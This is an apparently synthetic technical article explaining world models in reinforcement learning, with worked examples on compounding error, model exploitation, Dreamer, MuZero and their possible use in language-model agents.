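# World models in reinforcement learning and robotics, and whether they transfer to language-model agents

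## What a world model is and how an agent plans with one

A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, often together with a reward. A robot can use such a model to compare several movements before it makes one, and a game-playing program can use one to practise without running the game. The idea comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to learn which actions to take. In the past few years, researchers have also tried it on language models that operate browsers, terminals and other software.

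*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, including video predictors that take no action as input. The narrower sense is more useful for planning, because an agent can only compare two actions if it has a prediction for each.

### The basic terms

Take a robot arm that has to move a cup across a table. Reinforcement learning describes the task in these terms:

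- The state, s, is everything that determines what happens next: where the cup stands, how full it is, how slippery the table is.
- The observation, o, is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here a camera image and the angles of the arm's joints.
- The action, a, is what the agent does, such as a push or a grasp.
- The transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. If one push in fifty knocks the cup over, P(fallen | standing, push) is 0.02.
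- The reward, r, is a number that scores each step.
- The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value.
- The policy, π, is the rule or network that chooses the next action.
- The horizon is how many steps ahead a prediction or a plan reaches.

The value of a policy is the discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, it earns on average. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high value.

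Most real environments are only partly observed. A camera image does not show the weight of a cup, and two cups that look identical may behave differently under the same push. The agent therefore has to work from the history of its observations and actions. In principle, it can keep a probability for every possible state of the world, update those probabilities with the transition model after each action, and correct them by Bayes' rule after each observation. With camera images, that calculation is usually far too large. Many systems instead train a network to compress the history into a latent state, a compact vector that replaces the raw observation, and then predict how that vector changes.

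The compression can discard information the agent needs. In Zhu's extreme example, a network turns every history into the same constant vector, which makes the next vector perfectly predictable but useless for choosing actions.

### How it differs from its neighbours

A policy chooses a robot's actions and can do so well without explicitly predicting what will follow. A value function estimates the reward to expect from a given state onward, as a single number. It can assign a low value to a cup near the table's edge without predicting that the cup will fall. Of the three, only a world model predicts the outcome, so the same model can serve a new task as long as the physics stays the same.

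A hand-written simulator does the same job as a world model, but programmers supply its rules. The rules can be exact for a board game, but Zhu notes that it is hard to build sufficiently accurate simulators of people or of objects that touch and slide. This is one reason to learn the transitions from recorded experience.

A plain text predictor continues a text in a likely way. It may well have learned a great deal about causes and effects, but its task doesn't tie its predictions to actions the agent is considering. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models used as world models, a text world model differs in that it has to predict how the situation would change if the agent took a particular action. The same network can do both jobs, depending on its input and what it is trained to predict.

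### Two uses, and where they come from

An agent can use a world model to compare actions before acting. It proposes action sequences, runs each through the model up to the horizon, adds up the predicted rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total. Each predicted sequence, in which every step starts from the previous prediction, is called a rollout. Usually the agent carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning from each new observation helps correct the model's mistakes.

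An agent can also train its policy inside the model. The policy acts there, learns from the predicted rewards, and then acts in the real environment without any search. This moves the computation from decision time to training. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, names the Dreamer family of agents as the example of training in imagination.

Richard Sutton's 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes a program that mixes real and imagined experience in one loop. At each turn, the program picks a state, uses its policy to choose an action, and receives the next state and a reward, either from the world in a real step or from its model in an imagined one. It then updates its value estimates and policy the same way in either case. Real steps also update the model.

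In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested planning with imagined steps on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. Halfway through the second trip, a program without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal. A program that took 100 imagined steps for each real one generally found and followed the shortest path by the fourth trip.

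Sutton also opened a shortcut in a maze 3,000 steps into a run. Of three versions, only the one with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. The other two kept to the long route, which still worked, and so never collected the experience that would have corrected their models.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea to video games in 2018. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they point out that most earlier systems learned a model but still trained the policy in the actual environment. They replaced the environment with their model for one task, a scene from Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs. The set-up, which they describe more fully in *World Models* (2018), has three parts. One network compresses each frame into a vector of 64 numbers. A second network predicts the next vector from the current one, the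 action and its own memory, and also predicts whether the player dies. A controller with only 1,088 parameters chooses the actions. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained the two networks on them, and then trained the controller entirely within the second network's predictions.

### A worked example: push or grasp

Return to the robot and the cup. Moving the cup is worth 1 and a fall costs 10. Pushing succeeds 98% of the time and knocks the cup over 2% of the time, so its value is

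0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78.

Grasping succeeds 80% of the time. A failed grasp leaves the cup standing and the robot can try again one step later, at a discount of 0.9. The value of grasping, V, therefore includes a discounted copy of itself:

V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 0.8 / 0.82, or about 0.98.

A robot with the correct model grasps.

Now suppose the robot learned its model from a record of pushes in which the cup never fell. At a fall rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that a record of 50 pushes contains no fall, and a 13% chance for a record of 100. The model then predicts success for every push. Pushing gets a value of 1.0, which is higher than 0.98, so the robot pushes. The model is right about 98% of pushes, which would look excellent in a test of prediction accuracy, but the robot loses about 0.2 per cup by relying on it.

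The size of a model's error does not reliably predict whether it will lead the robot to the wrong choice. With these rewards, pushing is the better choice only if the cup falls less than about once in 450 pushes. If the model's fall rate were 4% instead of the true 2%, the estimated value of pushing would be 0.56, and the robot would still grasp. If the model's fall rate were zero, an error of the same size, the robot would push instead.

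The robot that pushes will discover its model's error when it falls, at a penalty of 10 per fall, and can then retrain the model. If a model instead wrongly rules out the better action, the robot may never try that action and so never discover the error, as in Sutton's maze with the shortcut.

### Errors that build on each other

The cup example needs only one prediction per attempt. Longer plans need many in a row, each starting from the result of the one before. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 50 steps are all right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 100 steps, it is about 37%. Error grows along a rollout because each step builds on earlier mistakes, which is called compounding error.

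Treating errors as independent is a simplification, and real predictions can be better or worse than it implies. After one wrong prediction, the model's next input may be a state that never occurs in the real world, and there its accuracy may drop well below 99%. In some physical systems, though, small errors die out on their own, just as a marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested this with simulated systems whose stability they could adjust. In the stable systems, the error soon levelled off. In the truly unstable ones, it grew so fast that they could not plot it. They conclude that long-range error depends more on the system itself than on the details of how the model is trained.

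One remedy is to keep the horizon short. Lambert and colleagues report that most work with model predictive control looks 20 to 30 steps ahead. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step gets a whole 20-step rollout right about 82% of the time. But with a short horizon, the agent cannot foresee anything beyond it. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, instead trained a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions directly, so that no intermediate prediction feeds into the next. They found that this model led to better choices of action than a one-step model.

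### When planning seeks out the model's mistakes

Planning makes a world model's errors worse, because a planner looks for the action with the highest predicted value, and that value can be high because the action is good or because the model overrates it. If a planner compares 1,000 sequences and the model badly overrates ten of them, it will probably choose one of those ten. Model exploitation means choosing actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) relates such plans to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker optimises until an image classifier mislabels them with high confidence.

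In Ha and Schmidhuber's early Doom experiments, the controller exploited flaws in the world model. It found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. The controller also took the prediction network's internal memory as input, which made the flaws easier to find.

To fix this, they added randomness to the predictions, using a setting called the temperature. The game's score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and a score of 750 counts as solving it.

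| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, so the controller had an almost perfect score in training but did no better in the real game than random play, which scores 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the skill the controller learned in the model transferred to the game. The temperature has to suit the task, and Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by testing in the real game.

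*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The models in the cup example meet this definition because the true model ranks grasping above pushing, 0.98 to 0.78, while the learned model ranks pushing above grasping, 1.0 to 0.98. The paper proves that if the agent may use any policy, including policies that change with time, such a pair always exists unless both models rank all policies in the same order or one of them rates all policies equally.

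This result shows that reversed pairs exist, but not that an agent will encounter one or that the loss will be large. The same paper defines a relaxed version of exploitation and derives a horizon within which an agent can avoid it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards while swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum and found only small differences, probably because it used a short horizon and replanned at each step. This was only one task, and a forgiving one because mistakes couldn't break anything.

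Other methods keep the agent close to the data, for instance by training several models and subtracting reward where their predictions differ. *SAFER* points out that the agent then misses any improvement that lies beyond the data.

### What would have to hold for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to act through tools, a browser, a terminal or a robot, and to read the results. It consists of the model and ordinary code that builds the prompt, passes the model's commands to the tools, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. According to Li and colleagues, many such agents remain largely reactive, going from the current observation to the next action with no explicit prediction in between.

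Before a language-model agent deletes a folder, a text world model could predict what the terminal will show and what will be lost, and the agent could then go ahead or reconsider. Four conditions would have to hold for this to work as it does for a robot.

- The agent needs a usable state. A web page shows little of the database behind it, and a terminal does not list the programs that depend on a file. Li and colleagues add that states in text are ambiguous and that there is rarely one correct next state, so it is hard even to score a prediction.
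- It needs a known set of actions. The robot had two options to compare. An agent at a terminal can type any command, and a planner can only choose among the candidates that something has proposed. Robotics has a related notion, the affordance, a pairing of a state with an action that can achieve its intended result there.
- The predictions have to be accurate about rare harms. Ordinary accuracy is not enough, as the 98% model of the cup showed, and logs of routine work may contain no disasters to learn from. Li and colleagues cite a study of company software in which language models often failed to predict hidden side effects that spread from one part of a system to another. They also report that simulated responses drift away from the real environment once an agent leaves the situations in the training data.
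- The decision has to depend on the prediction. A correct warning does nothing if the agent deletes the folder anyway, or if it would have left the folder alone without the warning. To measure the benefit, one has to compare what the agent does with the prediction and without it. A score for the prediction alone cannot settle the matter.

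## Dreamer: learning to act inside a learned simulation

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement-learning agents that train their policy on experience predicted by a world model. Most versions keep updating the model while the agent learns, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom model once, on random play. The agent acts, stores what happened, updates its world model on the stored experience, updates its policy inside the model, and acts again.

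*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version of Dreamer, which trained a policy to choose actions. The agent it replaced, PlaNet, had a similar model but searched for a good action sequence at every step. On 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps, against 332 for PlaNet. The best agent without a world model needed 100 million steps to reach 786. The second version, in 2020, passed human scores on Atari games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) fully describes the third version, DreamerV3, which most later work builds on.

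### From observation to latent state

DreamerV3's world model keeps two vectors. The recurrent state, h, carries memory from step to step. The latent state proper, z, describes the current moment. At each time step t, four things happen:

1. The sequence model updates the memory from the previous memory, latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. The dynamics predictor gives a distribution for the latent state before the new observation arrives: p(zₜ | hₜ).
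3. The encoder takes in the new observation and gives a second, better-informed distribution: q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ).
4. Three small networks, the prediction heads, read hₜ and zₜ. One reconstructs the observation, one predicts the reward, and one predicts whether the episode continues.

Suppose a robot has just pushed a cup. The memory now includes the push, so the dynamics predictor may assign a 98% probability to the cup standing and 2% to it having fallen. Once the camera image arrives, the encoder assigns nearly all the probability to one of the two outcomes. *DreamTest* (2026) uses the statistical terms "prior" for the prediction made without the image and "posterior" for the estimate made with it.

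An imagined rollout has no camera image, so the model skips step 3 and samples the latent state from the prior. Each sample represents one outcome, here a standing cup or a fallen one. The model doesn't need to generate images during the rollout, because the reward and continuation heads work directly on the latent state. The image head is used for training and for inspecting rollouts.

### The training loss

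The world model trains on short sequences from a replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience. Its loss at each step has three parts:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is high when the heads give a low probability to the observation, the reward or the continuation flag c, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. In each KL loss, sg (stop-gradient) marks the distribution that is held fixed. The dynamics loss therefore moves the prior towards what the encoder inferred from the observation, and the representation loss moves the encoder towards latent states that are easier to predict.

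If the only uncertainty in the scene is whether the cup falls, the divergence after a push is −ln 0.98, or 0.02, if the cup stays standing and −ln 0.02, or 3.9, if it falls.

On its own, the representation loss could make the encoder produce the same vector for every history, which is Zhu's extreme case. DreamerV3 guards against this by giving the term a tenth of the weight of the others and by switching off both divergence terms once they fall below 1. Training then depends only on the prediction loss, which favors latent states that retain the details of the image. Earlier models needed a different weight for complex 3D scenes than for games with static backgrounds. Hafner and colleagues found that combining the small weight with the cutoff works for both.

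### Learning from imagined rollouts

Dreamer's policy is a network called the actor. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of latent states. Each imagined rollout starts from a latent state that the encoder inferred from a real, stored observation. The actor samples an action, then the world model samples the next latent state and predicts the reward. This repeats for about 16 steps.

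In Minecraft, which runs at 20 steps a second, a 16-step rollout covers 0.8 seconds of play. Rollouts this short limit how much errors can compound, but they end long before most of the rewards arrive. Dreamer therefore uses the critic's estimate at the last state in place of the rewards that would follow. In the 2019 experiments, this made Dreamer much less sensitive to the choice of horizon than the same agent without a critic.

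To combine the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates, Dreamer computes a λ-return for each state in the rollout, working backwards from the end:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ × [(1 − λ) × v(sₜ₊₁) + λ × Rₜ₊₁], with R_T = v(s_T) at the last state.

Here s is the pair (h, z), and v(s) is the critic's estimate. The parameter λ sets the relative weight of the rollout and the critic.

A robot arm provides a three-step case. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, trained an arm to move balls between two bins, with a reward of 1 for grasping a ball, −1 for releasing it in the same bin and 10 for releasing it in the other. Suppose a rollout contains a grasp, a sideways movement and a release over the other bin, so the predicted rewards are 1, 0 and 10. Early in training, the critic knows little about the second bin and gives v(s₂) = 2, v(s₃) = 4 and v(s₄) = 1. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.95 and no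 predicted end of the episode:

- R₄ = 1
- R₃ = 10 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 10.90
- R₂ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 10.90) = 9.50
- R₁ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 9.50) = 9.21

With λ = 0, R₁ would be 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.80, which is the first predicted reward plus the critic's poor estimate, discounted. With λ = 1, it would be 9.83 and depend on all three predicted steps. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95, so it relies mostly on the rollout. If the model instead predicted that the episode ends after the second step, c₂ would be 0, R₂ would drop to 0 and R₁ to 1.09.

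The critic then trains to predict these returns. The actor compares each return with the critic's current estimate. If the critic had estimated the first state's value at 3, the grasp's return was 6.21 higher than expected, so the actor makes the grasp more likely. Actions that do worse than expected become less likely. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor from settling too early on one action.

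The actor can still exploit the model's errors because all the rewards in this calculation are predictions, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out. Two design choices reduce this risk. The actor and critic cannot change the world model, because doing so would make its predictions incorrect and too optimistic, as Wu and colleagues explain. In DreamerV3, the critic also trains on real rewards from the replay buffer, at a lower weight.

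### What the model encodes about actions and outcomes

The world model receives each action as a vector of numbers. It has no list of legal moves, and nothing in the vector marks an action as impossible, so it has to learn from attempts when each action works. On the ball-sorting arm, the command to move up or down works only while the gripper holds something. The model learns to predict that the same command with an empty gripper leaves the state unchanged. The actor then learns to avoid the command when the gripper is empty, because a wasted step delays later rewards and discounting makes delayed rewards worth slightly less.

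Dreamer therefore represents affordances only implicitly. To find out whether an action can work in a given state, one has to run the model and look at the predicted result. That prediction is a guess if the agent has never tried anything similar.

Dreamer predicts an outcome as a distribution over latent states, a reward and a chance that the episode continues. It doesn't predict harm separately, so harm counts only if it lowers the reward or ends the episode. In the DreamerV3 version of Minecraft, each lost heart subtracts 0.01 from the reward and each new item on the way to a diamond adds 1. Losing all ten hearts subtracts 0.1 in total and forfeits any reward the rest of the episode would have brought. SafeDreamer, which belongs with the robot safety filters, adds a separate prediction of harm.

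DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its prior, so no outcome has a probability of exactly zero. This prevents sudden jumps in the loss, but the resulting minimum probability does not reflect how likely an accident is. The actor uses the same 1% mixture when it chooses among discrete actions, so during training it occasionally tries actions it has already learned to avoid.

### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

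Reinforcement-learning programs usually need retuning for each new kind of task. Hafner and colleagues tested whether DreamerV3 could avoid this by running it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated robots and Minecraft. They compared it with specialised programs and with PPO, a standard general-purpose method that also had fixed settings. DreamerV3 can use the same settings partly because it compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1). This turns 1,000 into 6.9 but hardly changes 0.1, so the networks work with numbers of similar size even when tasks have very different reward scales.

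DreamerV3 beat PPO in every domain and beat most of the specialists. On a set of 3D tasks, it outscored two earlier agents that had ten times as much experience. But on ProcGen, a set of games with randomised levels, it only matched the best tuned program, and EfficientZero still did better when agents were limited to two hours of Atari play.

The team also blocked parts of the training signal on 14 tasks to see which mattered. DreamerV3 depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, and much less on learning to predict rewards and values. This makes sense for tasks with rare rewards, since the model can learn from every frame, even when the agent earns no reward.

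Minecraft was the hardest test. To get a diamond, a player has to collect or make 11 other items first, starting with a log, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. The agent received 1 point for each of the 12 items. With a discount of 0.997 per step, a reward 50 seconds away counts for 5% of its value, so the points along the way mattered. All ten of Dreamer's training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples, while no run with the three other algorithms found any. Dreamer's average score was 9.1, against 7.1 for the best of the other three.

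DreamerV3 did not find diamonds reliably. By the end of training, it got one in 0.4% of episodes. The game was also easier than the normal version because blocks broke faster and the agent could craft an item with a single command instead of moving a mouse through menus.

### Four physical robots

A robot can't collect 100 million steps of experience. Wu and colleagues trained the second version of Dreamer on four real robots without a simulator or demonstrations, using the same settings for all of them.

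| Robot and task | Training time | Result | Methods without a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged A1: get up and walk | 1 hour | Walks from a start on its back | Learned to roll over, but not to stand |
| UR5 arm: move balls between bins | 8 hours | 2.5 objects a minute, close to a person with a joystick | Grasped balls and dropped them in the same bin |
| XArm: move a soft object between bins | 10 hours | 3.1 objects a minute, similar to a person | Grasped the object and dropped it in the same bin |
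| Wheeled Sphero: drive to a fixed point | 2 hours | Reaches the point and stays near it | About as good as Dreamer |

In the most striking result, which comes from a single training run, the walking robot rolled off its back within five minutes, stood up 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. On the arms, the other methods learned to collect the small reward for grasping the object but never learned to carry it across. The world model gave no advantage on the driving task, which has a reward at every step and needs little foresight.

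The models made visible errors. In one imagined rollout of the ball-sorting task, an orange ball turned green while lying still. The error did not affect the arm's behaviour, because a ball of either colour earned the same reward.

### How new experience corrects the model

In the online versions, the agent's own behaviour exposes many of the model's mistakes. If the model overrates an action, the actor learns to choose it and the robot carries it out. The real result enters the replay buffer, the next round of training lowers the model's prediction for that action, and the actor stops favouring it.

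Wu and colleagues saw this process when conditions changed. After the four-legged robot had learned to walk, they repeatedly pushed it with a large pole. Within 10 minutes of further learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly got back up after hard ones. The XArm had trained after dark, and its performance collapsed when sunrise brought strong light into the scene. It recovered in about five hours, faster than training from scratch, and then exceeded its earlier level.

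This form of correction has two weaknesses. The first is that the agent has to make a mistake in the real world before the model can learn from it, so the method suits a small robot that can fall over many times but not a car. Even with these robots, hours of learning caused wear that could require repairs. The second is that the agent may avoid actions that the model underrates, as in Sutton's maze, and only the actor's randomness leads Dreamer to try them again.

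### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

Where mistakes have serious consequences, it would be better for an agent to learn from existing recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) attempted this with Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors, recorded as video with keyboard and mouse actions. The agent never interacted with the game during training.

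Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent network with a much larger transformer, the type of network behind language models. One network compresses each video frame. A second takes the earlier frames and actions and, in four passes, turns random noise into the compressed form of the next frame. On a single graphics processor, the model runs slightly faster than the game.

Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict the recordings. The researchers then add heads that predict the contractors' actions and the rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining a log or opening a furnace. The action head is now a policy that imitates the contractors. In the last phase, the world model stays fixed while this policy trains inside it, using λ-returns as before.

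In the test, each agent played 1,000 hour-long episodes in new worlds, using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. It received its next target item from a fixed list of 25 instructions, so it did not have to work out the order itself. The table gives the share of episodes in which an agent obtained each item.

| Agent | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 97.3% | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
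| Imitation, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 98.5% | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 99.6% | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 99.1% | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of imagined practice, because both agents start from the same world model and the same recordings. Practice made no difference for logs, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 17% to 29% and cut the average time to reach one from 17 minutes to 13. All seven episodes that reached a diamond were Dreamer 4's. If the two agents were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 128, so the difference is probably real, but the iron pickaxe result is much stronger evidence. The third row also shows that learning to predict video was better preparation for imitation than Gemma 3's far larger general training.

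Dreamer 4's 0.7% is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had human examples, a list of instructions and twice as much time per episode, while DreamerV3 had simplified controls and a readout of its inventory.

Hafner and colleagues also tested how much the world model depends on recorded actions. They trained it on all the video but included the actions for only 100 hours, then compared its predictions with the true video. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, it scored 85% on a measure of pixel error and 100% on a measure of visual structure. In another test, the training actions came only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and the model had to predict the effects of actions in two other dimensions that look completely different. It scored 76% and 80% on the same measures. Most of what the model learns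 about outcomes therefore comes from video alone, and a small amount of labelled data is enough to link those outcomes to actions.

### What takes the place of correction

An agent trained offline cannot try an overrated action and learn that it fails. Dreamer 4 instead uses several measures to make the agent less likely to encounter the model's mistakes.

The most direct one penalizes the actor for diverging from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. Since the copy does roughly what the contractors did, the actor mostly stays with actions for which the model has data. As with other methods that stay close to the data, the agent may miss a better strategy that no contractor used.

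Every imagined rollout also starts from a recorded situation. The researchers start only one rollout from each, so that practice covers as many different situations as possible. The world model trains on a random sample of all the recordings, while the policy trains on recordings in which the player completes a task. A world model trained only on those recordings would predict success too often.

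Other measures deal with compounding error. The network predicts the clean frame directly. Many video generators instead predict the change needed to reach it, but small flaws in those changes add up over a long video. The model also trains on slightly corrupted frames so that it learns to continue from imperfect ones, and at run time the researchers add a little noise to its own previous output.

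None of these measures lets the agent detect that a particular prediction is wrong. To test the predictions, the researchers had a person attempt 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and the person completed 14. In the best earlier Minecraft model, the person completed five, partly because that model generated large structures the player had never built. But Dreamer 4's model keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in memory, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves. The researchers suggest adding a small amount of corrective online data in future. They also trained the model on 180 hours of robot video, and people could steer the simulated robot to pick up objects, but the researchers did not train a policy for a real robot.

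An accurate world model may still fail to produce a good actor. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) trained DreamerV3 agents on four tasks in a row, after which they could no longer do one of the earlier tasks. With the world model frozen, the actor alone was then retrained in imagination, without any new real steps. The standard DreamerV3 update recovered the lost task in none of three runs, while training the actor to imitate imagined rollouts that the world model had scored recovered it in all three. The world model had retained the information needed for the task, but the standard method of training the actor from it was unstable. The experiment is small, but it suggests that Dreamer 4's link to an imitation policy may do more than keep the actor near the data.

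### Work since Dreamer 4

Most research in 2026 modifies parts of Dreamer. Zenke Lab's *New paper: Dreamer-CDP* (2026) presents a variant that learns without reconstructing images, because reconstruction can make the model focus on visually prominent details that are irrelevant to the task. According to the lab, earlier variants without reconstruction consistently did worse on difficult benchmarks. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses memory and tests its method on DreamerV3 and two related models that replace the recurrent network with other designs. *DreamTest* instead uses the same kind of latent model to predict whether a trained agent would fail from a given starting configuration, so that testers can search for failures without running every case.

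Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) reports that a team backed by the company Reactor published a full open reproduction of Dreamer 4's training process in July 2026.

The closest thing to a direct successor is a commercial project at Embo, a robotics company run by Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer and has since left Google DeepMind. In November 2026, Embo (2026) announced $110 million in funding and a plan to train one model on internet video, adapt it with data from its own humanoid robots, and let it practise in imagined scenarios. The announcement includes no experimental results, so it is still unknown whether the kind of practice that worked in Minecraft will also work for a humanoid robot.

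## MuZero: searching over moves with a learned model

DeepMind's MuZero uses its world model to search before every move, whereas Dreamer uses its model for practice and then acts without searching. MuZero builds a tree of possible action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and chooses an action based on the results. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched in much the same way, but programmers had given it the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero learns a substitute for those rules from its own play. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method and describes its tests.

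### Three functions

- The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Go it reads the last 8 board positions, and in Atari games the last 32 frames and actions.
- The dynamics function, g, takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function, f, takes a latent state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). In the search, these probabilities are known as the prior.

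The representation function runs once per search, on real observations. Every later state in the tree comes from the dynamics function.

### One pass of the tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree one node at a time. Each pass, called a simulation, consists of selection, expansion and backup. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Older versions of the method estimated a new position's value by playing it out with random moves, as *Minibal* (2026) explains, whereas MuZero uses the value estimate from f.

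For each action a from a node s, the tree stores the number of visits N(s, a), the mean value found so far Q(s, a), and the prior P(s, a). Selection starts at the root and at each node follows the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a))

ΣN is the total visits to all actions from that node. Q favours actions that have turned out well. The other term favours actions with a high prior but few visits, and it shrinks as an action is visited more. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, reaching only 1.29 after 800 visits.

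Take a one-player puzzle that pays 1 if the player solves it, with no discount, so that a value is an estimated chance of success. After four visits, the root looks like this:

| Action | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 2/1 = 0.25 |

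The search follows B to a node with two actions, B1 and B2. B1 has a prior of 0.6 and one visit, which returned a value of only 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.475. B2 has a prior of 0.4 and no visits, so its score is 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.50, and the search selects it.

B2 has no node yet, so the search adds one to the tree. The dynamics function computes the latent state that follows B2 and predicts a reward of 0. The prediction function estimates the value of this state as 0.8 and gives priors for the actions that could follow.

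The backup then carries the 0.8 up the path. B2 now has one visit and a mean of 0.8. B has three visits and a mean of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. The root scores are now 0.76 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.28 for C, so the next simulation also starts with B.

In games that award points during play, the backup sums the predicted rewards, discounting later ones, as Dreamer's λ-return does with λ = 1. MuZero also rescales Q to between 0 and 1 when a game's scores have no fixed range.

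After the simulations, MuZero picks its move according to the visit counts. If the search stopped here, MuZero would choose A with probability 2/5 and B with probability 3/5. Lowering a temperature setting makes the most-visited move more likely. At 0.25, the lowest temperature used in the Atari training, B's probability would be 84%.

The prior gave A 60% and B 30%, and the search reversed that order. Training then moves the prior towards the search's visit shares, so the next search from a similar position starts with a better guess.

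### Why the latent state need not resemble the board

To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of past play, encodes its first observation, and applies the dynamics function to each of the five actions that followed. At each step it compares its predictions with three targets: the reward received, the share of search visits each move received, and the later return. The return is the final result in board games, and ten steps of reward plus the search's value estimate in Atari games. The loss is the sum of the prediction errors and a small penalty on large network weights.

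MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and moves, and its loss never compares the latent state with the board or screen. The latent state can therefore leave out anything that does not help with those predictions, whereas DreamerV3 learned mostly from reconstructing its observations. This saves a lot of work in Atari games, where most of the picture has no effect on the score.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain when such a model is good enough. They call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if both give the same expected reward plus discounted next value for every policy and value function in the set. In the cup example, a push was worth 0.78 on average. A model that predicts a reward of exactly 0.78 for every push leads to the same decision, even though it never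 predicts a fall.

MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state, so it has to combine the possible outcomes of a gamble like the push into one prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later extension that adds a chance node between the action and the next state.

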